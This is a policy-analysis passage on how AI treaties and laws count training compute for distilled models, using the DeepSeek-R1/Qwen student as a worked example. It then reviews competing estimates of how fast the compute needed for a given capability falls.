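A distilled model relies partly on compute spent on its teacher, so a treaty must specify whose compute counts before anyone can determine whether the model is above or below the compute threshold. For one well-documented student model, the total ranges from 8 × 10^20 to 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP depending only on the counting rule.

### Four counting rules

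The compute behind a distilled model has four parts. F is the final run, in which the student trains on the teacher's material. B is the student's earlier training, which is mostly the pre-training of its base model. G is the computation the teacher performed to generate the material, and T is the training of the teacher itself. A counting rule determines which parts to add:

counted compute = F + b × B + g × G + t × T

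The weights b, g and t are each 0 or 1, which gives four natural rules:

- The last-run rule counts F alone.
- The whole-student rule counts F and B.
- The data-generation rule counts F, B and G.
- The full-lineage rule counts all four.

Busbridge and colleagues assign one weight between 0 and 1 to the compute used to train the teacher model and another to the compute used to run it. A laboratory that already has a teacher can set the training weight to 0. A regulator wants a figure that predicts what the student model can do, so it cannot leave out the teacher's training compute merely because the laboratory already had the teacher.

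According to Epoch AI, existing policies typically count the compute used to train the student but not the teacher's. Epoch's own estimates of training compute in effect follow the whole-student rule, since they include pre-training and post-training but not the generation of synthetic data. An authority that uses those estimates to check a developer's declaration would need to count the same way or adjust for the difference.

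### The 32-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1

The largest Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 is a good test case because its developers published most of the necessary figures. Alibaba says it pre-trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. The table combines that figure with those given earlier for R1 and its 800,000 answers.

| Part | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| F, the distillation run | 6 × 32 billion parameters × 4 billion tokens | 8 × 10^20 |
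| B, the Qwen base model | 6 × 32.5 billion parameters × 18 trillion tokens | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| G, R1's answers | 2 × 37 billion parameters × 4 billion tokens | 3 × 10^20 |
| T, the training of R1 | Estimate in the MIRI draft agreement | 4 × 10^24 |

The estimate for R1 comes from Scher and colleagues, and a rough check supports it. Pre-training DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about a fifth as much, for a total of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

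The figures for F and G are less certain. Developers often train on fine-tuning data two or three times, which would raise F to about 2 × 10^21. DeepSeek also discarded some of R1's answers before training. If it kept only one in ten, G would rise to 3 × 10^21. Either correction would barely change the larger totals, because the base model and the teacher each took more than a thousand times as much compute.

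Under the last-run rule, the student's count is 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the 10^22 FLOP threshold at which the MIRI draft starts monitoring training. Sixteen H100 chips running at half their peak speed could complete that run in a little over a day. Under the whole-student rule, the count is 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the data generation leaves that figure unchanged to two significant figures, and adding R1's own training raises it to 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

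Even the most inclusive counting rule leaves this student below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although it outscored GPT-4o in mathematics, science and programming. With an underestimate of 30%, the total would still be only about 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A treaty with the same threshold would therefore not have covered the student under any of these rules, but a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered it if the base model's training compute was counted.

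The last-run rule is also easy to exploit, because a developer could stop pre-training at a convenient point, call the result a base model, and restart the compute count from zero. The whole-student rule prevents this.

### A much larger teacher

Now suppose the teacher took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and uses 500 billion parameters for each token. Generating the same 4 billion tokens takes 4 × 10^21 FLOP. The last column of the table shows a 1.5-billion-parameter student that starts from the smallest Qwen2.5 model DeepSeek used.

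| Counting rule | R1 as teacher, 32-billion student | Large teacher, 32-billion student | Large teacher, 1.5-billion student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last run | 8 × 10^20 | 8 × 10^20 | 4 × 10^19 |
| Whole student | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| Data generation | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| Full lineage | 7.5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |

The full-lineage rule now puts both students at fifty times the AI Act's threshold. Their totals differ by less than 1%, although one has about twenty times as many parameters as the other. A student that learned nothing useful from the teacher would get the same figure, and so would a small model that a hospital trained on a few thousand of the teacher's answers and uses to sort appointment letters. Once the teacher is large enough, the total contains almost no information about the student, and the authority's testing queue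 fills with harmless models.

Each student's total should include all of the teacher's training compute, however many students the teacher has. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), a study of the energy that distillation consumes, divides the one-time energy used to prepare the teacher's outputs equally among the students. This is sound for energy, because the students share what was used, but it makes no sense for hazard, because a student learns no less when the teacher has many others. A drafter who divided the teacher's training compute in the same way would let a developer lower the figure for one model by training more of them. If a teacher trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP had a thousand students, each would be assigned only 5 × 10^23 FLOP of it.

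The data-generation rule had almost no effect in these examples because the students trained on a small set of written answers. It matters much more when a developer uses distillation throughout pre-training, with the teacher producing probabilities for every token. For 18 trillion tokens, a teacher the size of R1 would use 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times the pre-training compute of the 1.5-billion-parameter student. The larger teacher would use 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which alone would put that small student over the AI Act's threshold. The rule can therefore add almost nothing to the count for a strong reasoning model and a great deal to the count for a small general one, depending on how each was distilled.

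Companies distil models during pre-training. Epoch AI cites Meta's Llama 4 family, whose smaller models learned from a larger one called Behemoth. Epoch notes that one of the smaller models, Maverick, was technically "codistilled", which generally means that the teacher and student train together. In that case, some of the teacher's computations serve both models, and the treaty would have to specify whether to include them in each model's count.

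### The European Commission's guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the most detailed official counting rules. They interpret the AI Act but do not bind the courts. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, a provider should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If the provider started from existing weights, it must include the compute used to train them, so the compute for the Qwen base model counts. If it used synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, it must also include the compute used to generate that data, including the compute for any data it discarded.

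The Commission lets providers leave out some compute, including what they use to train a parent model for distillation, train reward models (which grade answers during reinforcement learning), run tests that do not improve the model, and run failed experiments. They may also leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because they may be unable to tell such data from the rest of the web. The EU thus follows the data-generation rule for private data and the whole-student rule for public data. The Commission explains the exemption for public data but gives no reason for excluding the parent model's training.

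The exemption for public data gives providers an incentive to publish their synthetic data. The small model phi-4 was trained unusually heavily on synthetic data, and Epoch AI estimates that generating it took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget. With the same proportion of synthetic data, a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training would count as 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold, if the provider kept the data private, but as 9 × 10^24 FLOP if the provider published it.

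In practice, the provider may estimate its compute from the model's architecture, as in the calculations above, or from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second × average utilisation

The European Commission expects estimates of training compute to be accurate to within 30%, and counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. A provider can estimate the compute for its own training run that accurately, but would struggle to do so for a teacher model that someone else trained. This may be one practical argument for leaving the teacher's training compute out of the count.

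A separate rule covers companies that modify another provider's model. As an indication, such a company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original model's training. For the Qwen base model, the threshold would be 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1,500 times what the R1 distillation run used. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a base model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. Even the lower of these substitute thresholds is about forty times the compute used in the distillation run.

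The one-third rule is poorly suited to distillation, which can greatly change a model's abilities with very little compute. It would probably exclude some reinforcement learning as well. R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics test rose from about 10% to 71% after additional training that, by Epoch AI's figures, used a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute. A company that did the same to someone else's model would stay below the one-third threshold. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the criterion at present. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and a treaty could apply that test without the one-third threshold.

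### California, New York and the MIRI draft

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. This is close to the whole-student rule. The definition mentions neither synthetic data nor teachers, so the 32-billion-parameter student's count would be 3.5 × 10^24 operations with either teacher, far below the threshold.

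New York's legislature took a different approach in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. The bill covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute. It also covered any model distilled from such a model, if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. This clause depends on whether the teacher is itself a covered model, which avoids adding up the teacher's FLOP. The $5 million minimum is meant to spare small projects.

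The minimum was too high to cover the kind of distillation that DeepSeek used. At MIRI's estimate of about $1 million for 10^24 FLOP, the distillation run would cost around $800, or $3.5 million including the base model, so the clause would not apply to the student even if its teacher were a covered model. The bill also defined distillation narrowly. It required a larger model to teach a smaller one through supervised learning, and the smaller one to have similar or equivalent capabilities. A specialist student with one hazardous skill and few of its teacher's other abilities might not qualify.

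The governor signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that moved it closer to California's law. Those amendments may have removed the distillation clause. A drafter can use the clause as an example from the 2025 bill, but should check the amended statute before citing it as law.

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues counts the least of a distilled model's training compute. It defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, which excludes a teacher model generating answers. Article IV, which sets the limits on training, does not mention a teacher's compute. The separate post-training limit applies to models that predate the agreement, so the compute already used to train an old base model does not count. Article IV also does not specify whether inspectors should add together the compute from successive runs on the same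 model.

Above 10^22 FLOP, the draft partly compensates for this, because inspectors are entitled to see the training data and could find a teacher's answers in it. Developers may also use only techniques on an approved list, which the draft says can cover data generation, so the technical body could refuse to approve distillation from certain teachers. None of this applies to the R1 student, because its distillation run falls below the monitoring threshold.

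| Text | Lowest relevant line | Student's base model | Teacher's outputs | Teacher's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, for systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Counts | Count unless public | Excluded |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Counts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| RAISE Act, 2025 bill | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Not specified | No separate count | Students of covered models covered above $5 million |
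| MIRI draft | 10^22 FLOP | Excluded if it predates the agreement | Excluded | Excluded |

### Seven accounting principles

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose a stricter standard. They worry about what they call the distillation loophole, in which a developer makes a model look cheap by leaving out the training of its teacher. Their seven principles are:

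1. Count all the costs and compute that a developer spends on the way to the final system, including the training of a teacher and the preparation of data.
2. Exclude the costs and compute behind open resources that already exist and that the developer obtains free of charge.
3. Exclude work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, provided it does not also improve the model's capabilities.
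4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which triggers the duties.
7. Update the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly, for example every three or six months.

The first principle goes further than the Commission's final guidelines, which exclude teacher models. Casper and colleagues cite the Commission in support of counting them, but they were describing the draft.

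The second principle reopens much of the loophole. DeepSeek trained R1 itself, so it would have to count the teacher's 4 × 10^24 FLOP, while Alibaba's open-weight Qwen base model would be exempt. Anyone else could download R1 and the Qwen model, repeat the procedure, and count only the distillation run and the generation of the answers, about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP. DeepSeek's count would be more than 3,000 times as high for an identical student.

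Casper and colleagues defend the exemption by arguing that records of open resources are unreliable and that these resources already provide a level of capability anyone can reach without effort. This is reasonable for a law meant to find new frontier capabilities, but a treaty with fixed capability tiers has a different purpose. If an open-weight teacher is in a listed tier, a student that inherits the ability belongs in that tier too, even if it runs on a laptop.

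They propose one limit on the exemption. Regulators may want to count a resource that the developer itself openly released, for instance within the six months before it began work on the new model. Otherwise, a company could publish a half-finished model and then continue training it without counting the compute already used. They also treat formal partners as a single developer, so that two companies cannot lower the count by splitting the work.

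The cost threshold in the sixth principle is practical for distillation because a developer that buys answers from a commercial teacher will have an invoice showing what it paid, even though it may not know how much compute produced them. But the amount can be small. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the 4 billion tokens in the R1 case would cost $40,000, well below any threshold set high enough to exempt ordinary businesses.

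### Unknown teachers, several teachers and text from the web

Commercial developers rarely publish the size of their models or the compute used to train them. This usually matters little under the data-generation rule if the student trains on written answers. Even a teacher that used 2 trillion parameters per token would need only 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP to generate 4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the compute used to train the Qwen base model. It matters much more under the full-lineage rule, because a teacher's training compute could be 10^25 FLOP or fifty times that.

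An authority could look up the teacher's training compute itself, so the student's developer would need to declare only the teacher's name and version. Notifications to the European Commission must give a model's compute to two significant figures, so the Commission should already hold confidential figures for the largest teachers on the European market. A treaty body could keep a similar register.

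When a student has several teachers, the full-lineage total grows with the number of teachers, not with what the student learned. Ten teachers of 5 × 10^26 FLOP each add up to 5 × 10^27, even if they all taught the same material. Weighting each teacher's compute by its share of the training text is easy to abuse, although it looks fairer. If a teacher of 5 × 10^26 FLOP supplies 1% of the text, its weighted contribution is 5 × 10^24, and a student built on the Qwen base model would stay below 10^25. Yet 1% of the R1 data would be 8,000 complete answers, which could well be enough to teach a narrow skill. Counting only the largest teacher avoids both problems but still gives no information about the student.

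Two models can also contribute to each other's training. R1 started from DeepSeek-V3's base model, and the finished V3 in turn learned partly from R1, as Casper and colleagues note. A simple sum of training compute could count the same pre-training run twice. A full-lineage rule would have to list every ancestor and count each one once. It would also need a stopping point, since a teacher may have had teachers of its own.

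Web text makes that point even harder to find. If the OpenAI models whose answers appeared in V3's web data were treated as teachers, their training compute would count toward V3's total, then R1's, and then that of every student of R1.

The Commission's exemption for public data avoids this, but it lets a developer post a teacher model's answers online and then collect them as public text. A narrower exemption would cover model outputs that a developer picked up in general web data without selecting them because a model wrote them. It would not cover a dataset, public or not, that the developer knew a particular model had written. The six-month limit that Casper and colleagues suggest for open releases could apply to such datasets too, so that a developer could not exempt its own data by publishing it shortly before training.

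### A record of parent models

The alternative to a more inclusive total is to ask developers to list a model's parents, meaning every model that supplied its starting weights, training text, probabilities or grades. This list could be very short for the 32-billion-parameter student.

| Parent | What it supplied | Amount | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (Alibaba) | Starting weights | The whole model | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in training |
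| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | Answers with reasoning | 800,000 answers, about 4 billion tokens | 3 × 10^20 FLOP to generate; 4 × 10^24 in training |
| Unidentified models | Text on web pages in the base model's data | Unknown | Unknown |

A single compute total is useful because it is available early, can be audited and, as Epoch AI points out, can be compared between organisations. A court can also apply a threshold to it without deciding how dangerous the model is.

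But adding the parts together hides how much each contributed to the model's abilities. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training that separated OpenAI's o1-high from GPT-4o probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Together with longer reasoning when the model is used, this training raised the score on GPQA Diamond from 48% to 77%. Epoch cautions that OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o. A total would show only a small increase in compute, so a record of the separate parts is needed to show that the increase went into reasoning. Similarly, the distillation run adds 0.025% to the Qwen student's total, and only the record shows that R1 was the teacher.

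A record of teachers depends more on the developer's honesty, because chips and electricity leave physical traces of a training run, but nobody can reliably identify a model's teachers from the finished model. Many commercial providers forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, so a developer that did this would have to admit a breach of contract in its declaration. The authority could make developers less afraid to declare their teachers by keeping declarations confidential and barring their use in commercial disputes. It could also compare declarations with teachers' customer logs, invoices and training data. These checks would catch careless omissions more often than determined concealment, and they work badly for a teacher that someone downloaded and ran privately.

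The record also cannot replace the compute threshold, because a list of parent models alone does not determine who owes which duties. The whole-student rule, plus the compute used to generate private data, gives a total that developers can calculate from information they mostly have, and that total can trigger the presumption. The teacher's training compute should be left out of the total and listed in the record. The authority can then use it, along with the teacher's test results, to choose models for testing.

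The duty to declare would need its own trigger. If it began at 10^22 FLOP, the R1 student's developer would have nothing to declare. If it began at 10^20, where a run costs about $100 at MIRI's rate, it would burden a vast number of small fine-tuning projects. A drafter could instead require a declaration from anyone who deliberately trains a model on the outputs or weights of a model in a listed tier, whatever the size of the run. A hospital that trains a student of a listed teacher to sort letters would then fill in a short form, and its model would not need testing unless something else about it raised concern.

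## Estimating how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Developers need less compute each year to reach a capability that someone has already reached, so even an accurate compute total becomes a poorer guide to what a model can do. Published estimates of the yearly reduction range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold, largely because researchers have measured different things. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a broad review that Epoch AI published in February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

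### Where the gains come from

Some gains come from a model's architecture, the way its parts connect. Before 2017, most language models were recurrent networks, such as the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which read text one token at a time. The Transformer, introduced that year, processes all of a passage's tokens at once during training and learns more from each FLOP. A later design, the mixture of experts, uses only some of a model's parameters for each token, as DeepSeek-R1 does. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) adopts an estimate from earlier studies that this design roughly halves the compute a model needs.

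Developers have also learned to balance a model's size against its training data. With 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a developer can train a model with 100 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, or one with 50 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. Kaplan scaling, an influential rule from 2020, put most of any extra compute into parameters. In 2022, the Chinchilla paper showed that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that using the older rule would have made little difference for small models, but at the compute budgets typical of 2023 it would have required 3.7 times as much compute for the same result.

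Better data may matter more than either, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but they now filter heavily and add text written by other models and chosen to suit the tasks they care about. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 (2023) still retains more information than the newer Qwen3 about obscure 2008 forum posts and internet spam patterns, which nobody thinks worth testing. Part of the gain therefore comes from devoting a model's capacity to the abilities that people measure.

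Post-training adds gains that studies of pre-training miss. Epoch AI cites rough calculations from 2023 in which a single post-training technique usually improved performance as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute. The largest recent step is reasoning training. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that it was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute on tests such as GPQA Diamond and MATH. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its research, compares the step to the arrival of the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Part of the gain comes from using more compute when the model runs, because a reasoning model writes many more tokens per answer. The gain is also mostly one-off, since a developer can adopt reasoning training only once.

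### Catch-up and frontier progress

"Algorithmic progress" can mean two rates. The catch-up rate is the yearly fall in the least compute known to reach a capability that some model has already achieved. If the first model to reach a certain score used 10^25 FLOP, and a year later another reached it with 10^24, the catch-up rate for that score was tenfold per year. Frontier progress is the contribution of better methods to the most capable models, expressed as the extra compute that older methods would have needed to match a new model. Researchers have to estimate this figure from scaling laws because nobody trains a frontier-sized model with outdated methods.

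Forecasters mostly want the frontier rate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, calculates the yearly growth of "effective compute" by multiplying growth in hardware performance per dollar (1.5-fold), hardware spending (2.5-fold) and algorithmic efficiency. Its conservative estimate is tenfold a year.

A treaty body needs the catch-up rate because a listed tier is fixed, and the body must know how small a training run can now reach it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, says that as the compute requirement falls, the threshold for monitored clusters has to come down, and at some point a dangerous training run fits on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. The frontier rate mainly helps the body predict when a model will first reach a tier.

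The two rates can differ widely. Distillation speeds up catch-up much more than it speeds up progress at the frontier. Epoch AI points out that if the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation can help a smaller run match the resulting model but cannot help another 10^25 FLOP run surpass it. Developers who are catching up also know that the capability is attainable, and can often read how the leader attained it.

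Any catch-up rate also depends on which compute is counted. Nearly all available estimates leave out the compute used to train the teacher model, and including it would make the measured fall slower. A treaty body should therefore use a rate measured with the same counting rule as its compute threshold.

### A regression on pre-training results

The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues. They collected results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, of which 103 were Transformers. They fitted an equation that predicts a model's error on text from its parameters, training tokens and year. They measure algorithmic progress as the effect of the year when parameters and training tokens are held fixed.

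*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the required compute halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year that most authors round to threefold. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold fall each year. A separate study of image recognition found a similar halving time of 9 months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months.

The equation assumes that progress is exponential and that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. The second assumption is false, and Parker Whitfill, an economist, argues that it could bias the rate substantially in either direction. Ho concedes in the Epoch essay that true progress could be as much as nine times slower than his paper's estimate. The study's scope is also a problem for a treaty, because it excludes post-training and measures error in predicting text, which is a poor guide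 to when a model could help with a weapon.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Tests of ability are more relevant, but a single benchmark is seldom useful for long. Early models score near zero and, within a year or two, new models score near the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that

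score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b determines how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Many models had scores on several of the same benchmarks, so the researchers could find the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all 1,324 scores. The estimated capability was 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

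To relate capability to compute, they used a second equation:

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

The parameter k measures how much capability rises with extra compute when methods stay the same, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, an average of 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six. With training compute held fixed, better methods would have taken about three and a half years to raise capability from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's.

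The result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 family gives k = 0.20 and a fourfold fall, while Llama 3.1 gives k = 0.12 and a twentyfold fall. The researchers could not explain this difference. Across the families, estimates range from onefold (no progress) to fiftyfold. The method also assumes that k is the same at every scale.

The sixfold figure is closer to a measure of frontier progress than of catch-up, because Ho and colleagues followed the most capable models and left out distilled ones. When they instead followed the models with the best methods at each date, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40. This estimate suits a treaty better, because an efficient small model matters for a compute threshold even if it is not among the most capable. They also traced the least compute used at each level of capability, which gave about tenfold, with a range from 2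 to 400, but they considered this estimate too unreliable to be their main result.

### The cheapest model at each score

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses this direct method as its main one. Its author, Aaron Scher, is also the first author of the MIRI draft agreement. He took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks, and training compute from Epoch AI's database. For each threshold score, he kept only the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The slope is the catch-up rate for that score.

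The rate of decline is easy to calculate by hand from two models of about equal ability. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about 7.5 months later and took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Before post-training, the two perform at nearly the same level.

- Fall in compute: 8.6 × 10^24 / 7.8 × 10^23 = 11.0
- Time between the models: 7.5 / 12 = 0.625 years
- Annual rate: 11.0^(1 / 0.625) = 11.0^1.6 ≈ 46

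The compute halved about every 2.2 months. The observed fall was elevenfold, and the figure of 46 assumes the same pace continued for another four and a half months. A fitted line reduces this problem by using more models over a longer period. The table shows Scher's results for each threshold score, with the weights he chose by judgement.

| Threshold score | Models on the line | Annual fall in compute | Weight |
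|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16-fold | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 70-fold | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 11-fold | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 9-fold | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 210-fold | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 17-fold | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 26-fold | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 17-fold | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000-fold | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 2-fold | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 11-fold | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 6-fold | 0 |

The median slope is 16-fold a year. The weighted mean, taken on a logarithmic scale, is 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60. He expected 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

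The row for a score of 45 has a large effect on the mean. Its line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also reached 45 with far less compute. Nobody invented dramatically better methods in that week. Without this row, the weighted mean falls from 57-fold to about 25-fold, while the median barely changes.

The method is also sensitive to errors in the compute estimates, because it selects the lowest figure at each score. An early version of the analysis gave rates of about 200-fold, until Scher found that Epoch's database had the wrong compute for a couple of models. GPT-4 is the first model on the lines for scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20. Weaker models had probably reached the lowest of these scores earlier with less compute, but they lacked either a score or a compute estimate.

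### The dispute over the sixtyfold figure

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* study, criticised the analysis in comments under the post. He argued that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher reran the analysis without them and found a weighted mean of 44-fold and a median that was still 16-fold. Shah withdrew the claim, but thought the mean had changed a lot given that only two models were removed. He also noted that some variants of the analysis produced slopes above 10^16-fold a year, which he took as a sign that the method was unreliable. Scher replied that this was a reason to distrust the exact number, and was why his own interval was wide.

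Shah suggested reporting separate rates for catching up with inefficient leaders and with efficient ones. A treaty body would benefit from this distinction. If the first model in a tier came from a developer that made up for weak methods with extra compute, the body should expect the known compute requirement to fall sharply within months, as soon as a more efficient developer reaches the tier.

Shah also raised the problem of benchmark tuning. Developers of later models are more likely to have trained for well-known tests, and test questions gradually leak into training data. Both make the compute needed appear to fall faster than it does, and Scher accepted them as important limitations. Epoch AI thinks tuning justifies only slightly more scepticism about high rates, because models generalise beyond the tests to some extent.

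They disagreed more about inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. Shah argued that training compute was once a good proxy for the cost of an ability, but that reasoning models shift much of that cost to inference. For example, with reasoning turned on, the newer Qwen model clearly outscores the older one, but Scher estimated that running it through the index cost about $38, compared with $3.40 for the older one. Scher replied that training a model to reason is an improvement in method like any other, and that the cost of inference is small for someone with a serious purpose. He cited a study in which a language model produced working software exploits for about $24 each. Shah answered that the cost does matter for the most economically useful tasks models can do today.

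Scher's position is better for a compute threshold, because the threshold applies to training and someone who wants help with a single weapon can afford long answers. Inference cost matters more for a tier covering large-scale use, such as running thousands of automated attacks at once.

Despite their disagreement, the two made similar forecasts. Of the models known to have scored at least 65, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had used the least training compute, about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It scored 65.9 in September 2025. Scher predicted that a year later the least compute needed to score 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentyfold fall, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. Shah's central forecast was 3 × 10^23, roughly a thirteenfold fall, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24, though he expected true catch-up progress to be slower than this figure implied.

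The forecast date has passed, but the current index cannot settle the forecasts because Artificial Analysis has changed the tests. A score of 65 no longer represents the same capability as it did in 2025, and the leading models scored only 53 when version 4.3 was announced in September 2026. Resolving the forecasts would require running the 2025 tests on efficient models from 2026 whose training compute is known. A treaty body that wants to measure catch-up itself would need to keep its old tests and run them on new models.

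### Inferring progress from prices

Algorithmic progress can be estimated from prices, which are public, when training compute is not, as is often the case. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and others found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, to control for competition, and divided the price decline by the improvement in hardware, about 1.3-fold a year. This left a fall of about threefold a year, which they attributed to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses their more exact figure for GPQA Diamond, 3.22-fold.

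This matches the threefold estimate from the 2024 regression, but the agreement is close to a coincidence, because prices reflect the cost of running a model, not of training it. A developer can train a small model for much longer than is efficient to make it cheap to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting inference compute about tenfold takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. Prices can therefore fall while training compute rises. A treaty body could use prices to check that small models are improving, but not to calculate how much training compute they need.

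### Controlled experiments

Researchers who estimate from finished models have to separate the effects of many changes that happened at once. Gundlach and colleagues instead trained small models and changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser, which adjusts the parameters during training. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the replacement of the LSTM by the Transformer, saved a factor of 7.9, compared with 21.7 if the separate savings are multiplied. With generous allowances for better data, mixture of experts and other changes they did not test, the total was still below 100. The 2024 regression had implied 22,000 for the same period.

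Most of the discrepancy disappears if some gains grow with scale. The researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size and found that the Transformer's error fell faster as compute grew. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, the trend implies a 352-fold reduction in compute. The switch to Chinchilla scaling adds a factor of 3.7 and everything else a factor of 2.6, for a total reduction of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Measured logarithmically, the two changes that depend on scale, the move to Transformers and the switch to Chinchilla scaling, account for 88% of the gain.

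A short formula shows how this happens. Suppose that a model's avoidable error falls in proportion to C^(−α) under an old method and to C^(−β) under a new one, where C is training compute. The saving from the new method then grows in proportion to

C^(1 − α/β)

where C is the compute the old method would have needed. With invented exponents of 0.05 and 0.10, the saving grows with the square root of compute, so a training run a hundred times larger saves ten times as much. If the exponents are equal, the saving is the same at every scale.

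These experiments used very small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and the main result extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the exact figures are sensitive to the exponent they measured for LSTMs. Epoch AI's essay quotes their earlier results, in which the total at 10^23 FLOP was more than 20,000. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reasoning training.

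### Why small training runs may gain less

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that reduces the compute needed by a factor of two at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 1,000 at 10^25. If those figures refer to the old method's compute, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP now takes 10^22, while one that took 10^15 takes 5 × 10^14. The method therefore brings an advanced capability within reach of a medium-sized run but barely improves a tiny one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20 over the whole period, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

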